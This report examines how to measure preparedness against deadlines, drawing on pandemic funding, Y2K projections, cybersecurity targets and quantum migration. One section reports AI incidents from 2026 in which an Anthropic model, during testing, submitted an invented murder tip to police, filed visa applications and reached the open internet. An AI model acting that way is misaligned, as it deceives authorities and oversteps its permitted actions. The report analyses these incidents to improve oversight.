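The fall in capacity itself is harder to measure. UN News' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026) describes progress in 2025, including in protection from emergencies, although this is WHO's account of its own work. The global self-report average of 64% is for 2024, before the deepest cuts, so it can't show their effect. Such scores would also respond slowly to cuts, because a government that loses half its field staff can still claim credit for its emergency plan, laws and laboratory building.

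The epidemic in Congo offers more direct but imperfect evidence. A month after the outbreak became known, a WHO official told CBS News that it was still spreading, and "that means we are missing cases" (CBS News' *Ebola outbreak still spreading in Congo* (2026)). YAC News, a small news site, reports in *Ebola is out of control in Congo after Trump's USAID cuts* (2026) that experts partly blame American aid cuts for late detection, because the cuts had weakened the systems for raising alerts and transporting samples. It also mentions war, mistrust and overwhelmed hospitals, any of which could have delayed detection even without the cuts. In allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026), the epidemiologist Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi argues that foreign help also came too late.

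International law has moved in the other direction, but slowly. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. According to WHO, countries can't sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on how they will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that result. Negotiators didn't finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly. In November they reaffirmed a new deadline of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet it, nearly five and a half years will have passed between the decision to negotiate and the first signature, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement. The delay followed a pandemic that had killed millions of people, so a crisis doesn't guarantee a short lead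 time.

So readiness can fall, which the time-to-ready formula doesn't allow for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country scores 70 just after a crisis, needs 80, and gains 5 points a year while donors pay. An assessor would expect it to be ready in two years. If the donors leave after one year and the country then loses 3 points a year as trained staff go elsewhere, its score peaks at 75 and falls to 66 by the end of the fourth year, leaving it less prepared for another emergency than it was just after the crisis. An assessor should therefore ask how much of a recent gain depends on temporary money, and assume that part will be lost when the money ends.

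Monitoring can lapse along with the capacity it measures. IPPS will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders. Unless someone takes over its yearly scorecard, the series will end while the indicators are getting worse.

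## How cybersecurity preparedness has been tracked against deadlines

The year 2000 computer problem is the one large case in cybersecurity where, unlike with a pandemic, everyone knew years ahead when the danger would arrive. Its records show how well simple projections of readiness performed. Three later efforts had weaker deadlines or none: a list of American reforms, a British target for 2025, and the replacement of encryption that quantum computers could break.

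### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so 1966 became "66". Many computers were therefore likely to mistake the year 2000 for 1900. *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998), by the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, describes some early failures. In 1995 computers at the insurer Unum deleted 700 records because a program read expiry dates of "00" as 1900. When Phillips Petroleum ran a test on a North Sea oil rig, a system that detects deadly hydrogen sulfide gas stopped working.

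From 1997, the 24 largest US federal departments and agencies reported every quarter how many of their "mission-critical" computer systems could handle the year 2000. Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman, used these reports to grade the agencies from A to F. In 1996 an agency could get a good grade by making a plan and putting someone in charge. A year later Horn required repairs, so the same grade took more work to earn as the deadline approached.

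Horn's subcommittee also projected when each agency would finish if it kept to its current pace. The Treasury's figures show how this worked. In February 1998 it had renovated 22% of its 327 critical systems, and the subcommittee expected it to renovate another 38% by 1 January 2000, seven and a half quarters later. That is about 5.1 percentage points a quarter, so the time-to-ready formula gives

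(100 − 22) / 5.1 = 15.3 quarters

The Treasury was projected to finish around the end of 2001, two years late, but all its critical systems were Year 2000 compliant by mid-December 1999, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). The earlier projections Horn published in December 1997 were even further from the outcome.

| Agency | Finishing year projected in December 1997 | Critical systems compliant in December 1999 |
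|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2019 | 420 of 420 |
| Labor | 2019 | 61 of 61 |
| Defense | 2012 | 2,100 of 2,106 |
| Transportation | 2010 | 609 of 609 |
| Treasury | 2004 | 323 of 323 |

The projections also changed a lot between reports. By June 1998 the subcommittee expected the Defense Department to finish about two years after the date change, roughly ten years earlier than it had projected six months before.

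The Education Department, which had only 14 critical systems, was an extreme case. According to Barr's *Meeting the Deadline, Mostly* (1999), Horn calculated in 1998 that it would not finish until 2030. The House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *Hearing to Review the Management of the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999) records that four of the 14 were ready in September 1998. Finishing the other ten in 2030 would mean completing about one every three years, which is too slow a pace for quarterly counts to measure. If the department completed one system in a quarter, the projection would be two and a half years for the rest, and if it completed none, the projection would be "never". The department finished all ten by March 1999.

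Projections for the whole government were closer, but every one of them was too pessimistic.

| When Horn or his committee made the projection | Projection | What agencies later reported |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | 63% of systems ready by 1 January 2000 | 99.9% in mid-December 1999 |
| October 1998 | 66% ready by the end of March 1999 | 92% |
| February 1999 | 20 of 24 agencies finished by the end of 1999 | 22 in mid-December |

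As late as November 1998, Horn estimated that nearly a third of systems would miss the March deadline (Government Executive, 1998), but only 8% did. The February 1999 projection (Nextgov, *Horn reports feds make headway on Y2K*, 1999) came much closer, partly because it covered a shorter period and the pace had already risen.

### Why the projections were wrong

Straight-line projections suit this kind of work poorly. An agency completes nothing during the months it spends listing its systems, deciding which to repair and planning the repairs, and later it may finish many at once. In February 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, was still assessing its computers, had no final strategy and was moving too slowly to meet the deadline. By that September it expected to finish renovating 99% of its critical systems within days, though it still had to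 test them and put them back into service. An assessor who tracked each stage separately would have predicted this acceleration earlier than one who counted only finished systems.

The government also tried much harder as the date approached. Agencies spent $815 million on the problem in the 1997 financial year and $4.1 billion in 1999. President Clinton appointed a full-time coordinator, John Koskinen, in February 1998. The Office of Management and Budget moved the deadline for finished systems up from November 1999 to March 1999, which left nine months for further testing. It also decided to ask 15 agencies for monthly repair schedules, according to its *5th Quarterly Report*.

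The report cards themselves probably contributed. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), from Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that the Energy Department credited such highly visible measures with getting senior managers' attention. Horn's 2019 date for that department proved wrong, but it may have been a useful warning. He had said that the dates assumed no increase in the rate of progress.

The administration disliked this method. In Nextgov's *Feds get a D for Y2K progress* (1998), Jack Gribben, a spokesman for Koskinen's council, objected that Horn's grades depended on forecasts, while the official report described where agencies were at the time. Gribben was confident that the vast majority of systems would be ready, and he was right. But the official figure was then 50%, which gave nobody else a reason to share his confidence. Others would have needed to know how much more money and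 staff the agencies were about to get, and how much faster they could work as a result.

Progress looked faster partly because the agencies' list of critical systems shrank, from about 7,300 in August 1998 to 6,123 in March 1999. Some systems may have been retired, but the House committee had already found that the Defense Department was removing systems from its list by reclassifying them as non-critical. The committee's projection was still too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. The share of systems that were ready rose 42 percentage points between those dates, 2.6 times the projected 16 points, while the number of ready systems rose from about 3,650 to about 5,630, only 1.7 times the projected increase.

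The early figures were also unreliable because agencies reported on their own progress. The Defense Department's inspector general estimated that the department had adequately validated only 109, or about a quarter, of the 430 systems it reported as compliant in November 1997.

An agency could also finish its own work and still be unable to do its job. The Social Security Administration started early and usually got top grades, but it relied on a Treasury service to issue its monthly payments. By February 1998 that service had finished only 16% of its critical systems, and none in the previous three months. The date that mattered to the 48 million people expecting a payment was when both organisations' systems would work together. In 1999 the government began tracking this directly, choosing 43 programmes that affected people's health, safety or well-being and requiring end-to-end tests of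 each. By mid-December only 30 were fully tested and ready, although 99.9% of critical systems were compliant.

### Whether the work prevented a disaster

*Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000) reports that few failures affected the public when the date changed to 2000. A ground station for a Defense Department intelligence satellite couldn't process data properly until 3 January. A system that warns pilots about dangerous changes in wind stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in a storm. The federal government's final compliance figures were therefore a good guide to what happened. Private companies were probably less forthcoming, and Koskinen suspected that some weren't reporting minor faults.

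GAO concluded that critical services could have been disrupted if any major part of the country had neglected the problem. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, have replied that countries and organisations that did far less also avoided serious trouble. This is a strong objection because the American government had expected some of those countries to suffer, and the State Department had allowed embassy staff to leave Russia, Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine before the new year.

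The comparison is weaker than it looks. The United States had almost half the world's computing capacity and depended on it more than other countries did. Countries that started late could use corrections and repair tools that others had already paid for. According to Willemssen, American embassies gathered much less detailed information about failures abroad than the government collected at home.

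American systems that nobody repaired provide better evidence. By mid-February 2000, 872 organisations had sent the Medicare health programme at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of these to healthcare providers that hadn't upgraded. These unrepaired computers did fail, but the damage was returned paperwork, whereas the broken gas detector on the oil rig could have killed people. The repairs almost certainly prevented some serious harm, but this doesn't show that federal agencies needed to spend all of their $8.4 billion. For billing systems, it might have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

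Anyone who sets a required level of preparedness for AI could face the same argument afterwards. If a country prepares and no disaster follows, the preparation may have worked or the requirement may have been too high. One of the few ways to tell which is to keep a record of failures in less prepared organisations.

### Counting the Solarium Commission's recommendations

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national strategy against cyberattacks, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. The commission and its successor have since counted how many the government has carried out.

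| Year of the count | Fully implemented | Approximate number out of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.5% | 25 |
| 2024 | 48% | 39 |
| 2025 | about 35% | 29 |

The first figure is from Edwards (2022), in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*, and the other two are from HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025). An assessor in 2024 would have seen a gain of 17.5 points in two years. At that pace, the government would have completed the list around 2030.

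A year later that projection no longer held. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status, the first reversal since the counting began. The net loss was about ten of the 39, also roughly a quarter, so new completions can have offset very little of it. A straight line from the 2022 count to the 2025 count rises only 1.5 percentage points a year and reaches full completion in the late 2060s, while a line through the last two counts slopes downward and never reaches it.

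This error is the opposite of Horn's. He assumed that effort would stay the same, and it rose, but here it fell. The 2025 report listed restoring funding for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the State Department among the most urgent fixes. It also called for bringing back a council through which government and infrastructure companies had coordinated their plans. The country had recently lost all of these, as happened with pandemic preparedness when donors left.

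The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) classes a further 34% of the recommendations as nearing implementation and 17% as on track. Adding these to the first 35% gives 86%, but that total includes the "on track" group, whose label is a forecast with no date. An assessor could test how reliable the label is by counting how many of the recommendations that were on track in 2022 the government had completed by 2025.

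Even an accurate count would leave out how much each recommendation matters and how well it works in practice. Every recommendation counts for the same 1.2% of the total, whether it asks for a minor report or a new agency. A recommendation to create an office can count as complete when the office opens, long before it does its job well. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director on the commission's advice, but strengthening its authority was another of the urgent fixes in 2025.

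The list also reflects what seemed necessary in 2020, and more is probably needed now. But a fixed list keeps the yearly counts comparable. The commission's successor could keep counting progress on the original 82 recommendations and start a second list for new needs.

### Britain's 2025 target

Britain's Government Cyber Security Strategy, published in January 2022, called for critical functions to be "significantly hardened to cyberattack by 2025" (Trendall, 2025, *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*). It also called for the whole public sector, including local councils, to be resilient to known weaknesses and methods of attack by 2030.

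To find out how prepared it was, the UK government introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which independent assessors examine departments' most important computer systems. Departments identified 72 critical systems, and assessors had examined 58 of them by August 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The assessors found significant gaps. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) reports that several fundamental controls were at low levels of maturity, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring systems for attacks, and planning how to respond to attacks.

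The auditors concluded that the government would miss the 2025 target. They thought even 2030 would be "ambitious", according to Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO*. The strategy had allowed four years, from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. If the government meets the 2025 target at the end of 2030, the work will have taken nine years. The government will also have missed its second target, because the 2030 goal covers thousands of organisations that were not expected to be ready in 2025.

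The results may even have been too favourable, because GovAssure left out the oldest technology. Departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* explains that officials excluded them because many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to such old systems. That is a sensible reason not to use the same checklist, but these were probably the systems the government most needed to assess.

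Staffing is likely to determine how quickly the government can close the gaps. One in three of its cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half were vacant. A department can buy monitoring software in a few weeks, but it does little good if nobody reads the alerts. Funding was also less secure than the target implied, because departments often spent it on other priorities.

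GovAssure had completed only one round, so its results couldn't show a rate of change. The auditors' doubts about 2030 were a judgement based on staffing, funding and slow progress. An assessor could measure the rate by having the same 58 systems examined again against the same controls and reporting any additional systems separately.

The government has since promised a new baseline for national resilience and a Cyber Resilience Index for critical infrastructure, both in its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025). Even if the government repeats the index every year, it will have no usable trend until the second or third edition, which will come quite close to 2030.

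Independent examination made Britain's GovAssure reviews much more informative than the early American reports on the year 2000 computer problem. The US Defense Department counted systems as compliant on their managers' word, and only an audit revealed how few had been properly checked. The British government learned from GovAssure that it was far behind while it still had some time to respond, though not enough to meet the first target.

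### Mosca's inequality and quantum computers

Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and government messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could solve some of them. Encryption methods that should resist such a machine already exist, but organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods and replace them. Attackers can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a capable quantum computer.

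The mathematician Michele Mosca, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the timing problem into a short inequality. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years migration to new encryption takes, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 7 years, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years. Because 10 + 7 is more than 15, the organisation is already too late. Every message it encrypts the old way between years 5 and 7 will be readable before its 10 years are up. To avoid this, the organisation would have to finish migrating by year 5, which means it should have started two years ago.

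The inequality is closely related to the margin between an arrival date and a readiness date, but the relevant arrival date is *x* years before the computer arrives, because messages sent under the old encryption start to be at risk then. The margin is therefore (*z* − *x*) − *y*, or (15 − 10) − 7 = −2 years. It depends heavily on *x*, how long the secrets matter.

| Invented example, with migration taking 7 years | Years of secrecy needed | Margin if the computer arrives in 15 years | Margin if it arrives in 8 years |
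|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures on software updates | 0 | +8 | +1 |
| Commercial negotiations | 3 | +5 | −2 |
| Diplomatic messages | 10 | −2 | −9 |
| Medical records | 30 | −22 | −29 |

For medical records in this example, even an instant migration would leave some secrets exposed, because the 30 years of required secrecy already exceed 15. Migration would still keep messages sent near the end of the 15 years from being collected under the old encryption, but it can't protect copies that somebody has already made. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a file, *x* is zero as long as nobody has to rely on old signatures later, because an attacker needs the quantum computer when forging a signature.

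By the middle of 2025, several authorities had set dates for migration.

| Authority | Intermediate date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draft of November 2024 | Discourage widely used vulnerable methods after 2030 | Ban them from its standards after 2035 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | Complete the most important migrations by 2031 | Complete all migration by 2035 |
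| European Union roadmap, June 2025 | Protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 | Migrate as many other systems as feasible by 2035 |

Mosca's inequality shows what these migration deadlines assume about when a suitable quantum computer will arrive. An organisation that finishes migrating in 2035 and needs its data to stay secret for another ten years is safe only if no hostile state has such a computer before 2045. If it finishes in 2031, that year becomes 2041. Nobody knows when a hostile state will have such a computer, so nobody knows whether the deadlines are prudent.

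In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits, its basic units, could break a common form of encryption, RSA with 2,048-bit keys, in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. No machine at the time was close to that size. But better methods alone had cut the required number of qubits twentyfold in six years, so an assessor who extrapolated only hardware growth would have put the arrival date too late. Gidney didn't expect a big enough machine by 2030, but he supported NIST's dates because he didn't want security to depend on slow progress.

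Lead times are another reason for caution, because counting only from the published standard to the last upgraded computer would leave out a large part of the total. NIST asked cryptographers for new methods in December 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024, more than seven and a half years later. Most organisations couldn't seriously begin upgrading until then.

Some of the migration has since gone very quickly. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that nearly 2% of connections using the latest web encryption had quantum-resistant protection in early 2024. By October 2025, it reported that more than half of traffic from human users had this protection. The two figures cover slightly different traffic, but the rise is far too large to be explained by that difference.

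The work will almost certainly take longer than the two years or so that a straight line through these figures would suggest. The figures rose because a few companies updated the browsers that most people use, so hundreds of millions of users migrated without doing anything. They also cover only how a browser and a website agree on a secret key, not digital signatures or the old equipment in factories and power stations that someone has to replace by hand. Because the easy work came first, a projection from early progress will tend to be too optimistic, unlike Horn's projections, which were too pessimistic because they were made when the slow work was being done.

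### What a fixed date made possible

Officials preparing for the year 2000 could work backwards from a fixed date. When they realised how long testing would take, they brought the deadline for finished systems forward by eight months, and they knew exactly how much time this left. Horn remarked in 1997 that the administration could not issue an order "postponing the coming of the millennium". Koskinen's account in Government Executive, *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), also describes the deadline as immutable.

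The fixed date also made delay visible. An agency projected to finish in 2019 was clearly going to miss the deadline, and no manager could argue that the danger might come later than expected. The Solarium recommendations have no such date, so a fall from 48% to 35% doesn't mean anyone has missed a deadline. The British government chose its 2025 deadline itself, and nothing in particular would happen when it passed. Attackers were already breaking into public bodies and would continue afterwards. Organisations facing the threat from quantum computers can always find an expert who expects it to arrive later, which makes it tempting to postpone an expensive migration by another year.

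The year 2000 requirement also changed little while agencies worked. A computer that could handle the date correctly in 1998 could still do so in 1999, provided nobody introduced a new fault, and no opponent was looking for a way around the repairs. The Solarium reforms and the British target both concern attackers who keep improving, so a department may have to repeat work it has already finished. The quantum case is in between, because the new encryption is a fixed technical requirement, but mathematicians may still find weaknesses in it.

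Because agencies knew the date, they also made plans for the weekend itself, backed up their data, and had staff ready to repair whatever failed. A central office collected reports twice a day. These preparations are one reason so many faults lasted only hours, but maintaining them for years while waiting for an attack of unknown date would be very expensive.

Finally, the arrival of the year 2000 tested every projection and compliance figure on the same day, so we can say how wrong Horn's dates were. A government preparing for AI can't set the date when advanced AI arrives, but it can create some of these conditions. It could announce that on a set day each year, outside testers will check whether hospitals and utilities can install an urgent software fix within three days. Managers would then have a date to work towards, and an assessor would have a result to compare with the previous year's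 projection.

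## Checking that a rising score means growing ability

An outside test of how fast hospitals install an urgent software fix measures what they can do. Most readiness scores instead count laws, plans and offices, which a government can add without getting better at handling an emergency.

### Copying the form of a working institution

*Isomorphic mimicry* means copying a working institution's outward form without its function. Pritchett and colleagues took the idea from sociologists who study organisations and used it to explain why reforms in poor countries often produce modern-looking agencies that don't do their jobs.

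An organisation can justify itself by its results, or by pointing out that experts approve of the same structure elsewhere. Citing expert approval is usually easier, and foreign donors often reward it. Even honest staff then have good reason to follow the approved procedure and little reason to find out what works locally.

Mozambique, for example, passed new budget laws and introduced a state-of-the-art system for tracking public money. It scored above every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a standard donor assessment of financial management. But its average grade there was a B for changes to laws and formal systems and a C for putting them into practice. Officials complained that the new system needed management skills their offices lacked, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

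India's rural schools show how mimicry can make a trend misleading. In 1996 researchers found that 48% of teachers were absent in the states they surveyed. In 2001 the national government began a large programme that paid for buildings, hiring and training. Enrolment rose, and many people regarded the programme as a major success. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%. Separate testing across the country found almost no systematic improvement in reading or mathematics. Getting more children into school was a real gain, but an assessor who tracked only enrolment would have seen steady progress and missed that teacher attendance had not improved in twelve years.

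Cambodia's land-titling programme, another of the paper's cases, is an example of *premature load bearing*, in which a new institution has to do too much too soon. The programme began in 2002 with land whose ownership was clear, issued more than a million titles and won wide praise. It was supposed to move gradually to disputed land, where local organisations would have to settle competing claims, but it had given much less attention to recruiting and training those organisations. It ended in September 2009 amid protests. An AI regulator could build a similar record by closing minor complaints, then fail in its first case against a company that contests it.

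### What misaddressed letters can measure

The experiment with misaddressed letters avoids the problem of mimicry. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) addressed letters to non-existent businesses and timed their return to the United States. Each envelope carried a return address and a request to send it back, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the same name. About 60% of the letters came back, after more than six months on average. Finland returned all ten of its letters within 90 days and Egypt none.

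Every country would have scored full marks on a policy checklist, since all had accepted the same rule on returning such letters. The researchers gave postal workers an ordinary task without telling them it was a test, and could see the result without asking any government for its opinion.

| Country | Letters returned, out of ten | Returned within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 9 | 7 |
| France | 9 | 5 |
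| United Kingdom | 9 | 2 |
| Benin | 9 | 0 |
| Lithuania | 8 | 8 |

These figures from Chong and colleagues also show why a test needs a time limit. Benin does slightly better than Lithuania without one, but within 90 days Lithuania had returned eight letters and Benin none. A response to an AI incident may be useless if it comes three months late.

Ten letters are enough to distinguish Lithuania from Benin, but the difference between France and Britain could easily be chance. For a country that returns about half its letters, an assessor would need about 50 letters a year to be fairly confident that a change of 20 percentage points was real. The test was also easier for some countries than for others. The Dish's *Return To Sender, Eventually* (2013) quotes a report that the American post office was by far the fastest of those that returned all ten letters, but its letters never had to cross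 a border.

### Five checks on an AI institution

An assessor can start by observing the work itself and finish with staffing figures, which are weaker evidence of present ability but can give early warning of a decline.

| Check | Main cost | How an institution can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced test | A few hours of staff time, and the risk of a false alarm | Learn to recognise the tests |
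| Exercise | Days of senior officials' time, after weeks of preparation | Choose an easy scenario or rehearse the answers |
| Timing real incidents | Little, once somebody keeps a log | Record discoveries late, or stop looking for incidents |
| Outside audit | Weeks or months of specialists' time | Restrict what the auditors see |
| Staff and budget against workload | A few days a year | Count vacant posts as staff, or close cases without investigating them |

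An outsider could run an unannounced test by reporting an invented AI incident to a regulator on a Saturday night and timing how long a qualified person takes to reply. Someone senior at the regulator has to agree beforehand and be able to stop the test, because a false report can take staff away from a real emergency. The testers should also vary the sender and the story. If every test letter in the postal experiment had carried the same well-known return address, a post office could have improved its score by looking out for that address.

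In an exercise, officials and companies work through a simulated incident together, which can test decisions that nobody would want to trigger by surprise, such as disconnecting an AI system from a power grid. In January 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, drawing on two exercises it had run with government and industry specialists in 2024. The World International Conference's assessment also found that only a minority of countries had stable arrangements for joint exercises across borders. This is evidence that governments have begun to practise, but it doesn't show whether they are getting faster. To measure that, organisers would have to publish how long participants took to order a shutdown and whether they had corrected the failures from the previous exercise.

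Audits can uncover problems that an exercise misses. An auditor might pick 20 closed incidents at random and compare each report with the original computer logs. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which suggests how long an audit can take, and Anthropic's redactions show how a company can limit what the public learns. An assessor should therefore record who chose the auditor, who set the questions and who could remove findings before publication.

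Comparing staff with workload is the best way to anticipate when an institution will be relied on before it is ready. Suppose a new agency gets 200 incident reports a year, and each takes 40 hours to investigate. The number of reports grows by 50% a year, while investigators' available hours grow by 10%.

| Invented figures | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 300 | 450 |
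| Hours needed | 8,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Hours available | 12,000 | 13,200 | 14,520 |
| Share of capacity needed | 67% | 91% | 124% |

The agency would pass an inspection today and probably next year. The year after that, it would be 3,480 hours short and leave 87 reports uninvestigated, even though its staff had grown every year. A single large incident could overwhelm it sooner.

### Eighty-one days to report a false police tip

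An assessor can use a real incident from 2026 to time detection and reporting at an AI company. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, while Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on example tasks on randomly selected web pages, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms.

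Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test records, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, whereas the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows seven days for detection and one for notification. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review, but it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it probably knew enough by then to send a preliminary warning.

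Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world effects. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. That prevented harm, but it is poor evidence that the police can detect false tips from AI. They didn't know about this one until Anthropic told them, and a filter that discards an invented anonymous sighting may also discard a genuine one.

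Other incidents also went undiscovered or unreported for months. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August. The company told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a separate search for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

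Anthropic found these cases because it looked for them, so before comparing companies' incident counts, an assessor should ask how much of its own models' activity each company reviews.

Anthropic has since built a tool to block such behaviour, and says that in its own tests the tool blocked every case in its report. This is weak evidence of how the tool would handle the next incident, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. In a better test, outsiders would stage new incidents in a closed environment, without telling the tool's developers what to expect, and measure how many the tool catches and how quickly.

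### Whether reporting laws would have helped

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an AI incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Both deadlines apply only to "critical safety incidents".

California's definition covers events in which someone dies or is injured because a person gained access to a model's weights or altered them, or because the developer lost control of the model. It also covers events in which a catastrophic risk results in actual harm, or a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip fits none of these, since it injured nobody and misled the police rather than Anthropic. New York modelled its law closely on California's, so its deadline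 probably wouldn't cover the tip either.

Even if both laws had covered it, they would have made little difference, because their deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident.

| Rule applied to the false tip | Would it cover the tip? | Latest report after discovery on 28 September | Total delay since the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Almost certainly not | 13 October | 87 days |
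| New York, 72 hours | Probably not | 1 October | 75 days |
| What Anthropic did | | 7 October | 81 days |

Anthropic would have met California's deadline with six days to spare. It would have missed New York's by six days, but even meeting New York's deadline would have left the police uninformed for 75 days. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company some reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to review a fixed share of their models' activity within a week. Assessors could separately report how long after an incident occurs the company discovers it.

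A broader requirement followed on 9 October, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. This would cover a false tip, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't specify the penalties or how the government would enforce the requirement. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Companies might then report more incidents even if no more occurred, and an assessor could easily mistake the rise for growing danger or better detection.

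### When governments invest for the index

Levy Yeyati's warning that governments may "invest for the index" applies most to indices that reward documents. A ministry can commission an AI strategy in a few months, while training inspectors may take years. If both earn the same points, officials who want a quick rise in the ranking will choose the strategy. They may even take staff off inspections to write it, in which case the score rises while ability falls.

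Defenders of rankings can reply that publicity makes leaders pay attention. Horn's report cards seem to have had that effect before the year 2000, but he soon stopped giving good grades for plans and began to require repairs.

The outward form of an institution can also be a real first step. Inspectors can't enter a data centre without legal powers, and Mozambique's new system moved money more efficiently than the old one, even though its practice lagged behind its laws. A gap between form and function is therefore normal for a year or two. It is much stronger evidence of mimicry if it remains after the point when similar institutions have usually started working, as it did in India's schools.

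An assessor can look for this by following both measures. Suppose a country needs 90 out of 100 on each.

| Invented figures | Two years ago | Today | Yearly gain | Years to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and plans in place | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Test incidents handled on time | 30 | 34 | 2 | 28 |

The first row suggests that the country will be ready in six months, while the second suggests 28 years. If testers stage only 100 incidents a year, a gain of 4 points could be due to chance, so the second date is very uncertain. Still, there is no good evidence that the new laws have improved the response. The assessor should use the second row for the forecast and ask what is delaying the work.

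An index could make better use of governments' desire to rise in the rankings by awarding most of its points for test results. Governments would then invest in training people and fixing systems to raise their scores. They would also try to predict the tests, so the testers would have to keep changing them while holding the difficulty steady enough to compare scores from year to year.

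## Calculating the chance of being ready in time

An assessor who knows how fast an institution is improving, what level it needs and by when can begin with a quick test:

ratio = actual yearly gain / required yearly gain

In the opening example, country A gains 2 points a year and needs 5, so its ratio is 0.4. Country B gains 12 and needs 10, which gives 1.2. A country with a ratio below 1 will be late unless it speeds up.

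### The test for the Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations uses a version of this ratio for its Sustainable Development Goals, which contain 169 targets on poverty, health, education and other matters, most of them due in 2030. The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Progress Chart 2021 Technical Note* (2021) divides an indicator's actual growth rate, usually since 2015, by the rate needed to get from the starting value to the target by 2030. The current method, in the United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026), extends the trend to 2030 and calculates how much of the distance the world will have covered:

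share of distance = (projected 2030 value − starting value) / (target − starting value)

| Share of distance | Official label |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | On track or target met |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | Moderate progress, but acceleration needed |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Marginal progress, and significant acceleration needed |
| 0 to 0.10 | Stagnation |
| Below 0 | Regression |

The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2023) had only three labels, so an indicator on course to cover 15% of the distance to its target got the same label as one on course to cover 90%.

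Both versions measure from the starting year, which can make a late project look better than it is. Suppose a country scored 20 in 2015, needs 80 by 2030, and has gained 3 points a year. By 2025 it scores 50 and is on course to reach 65 by 2030, which would cover 75% of the distance from 20 to 80. But it now has to gain 30 points in five years, or 6 a year, which is twice its current pace.

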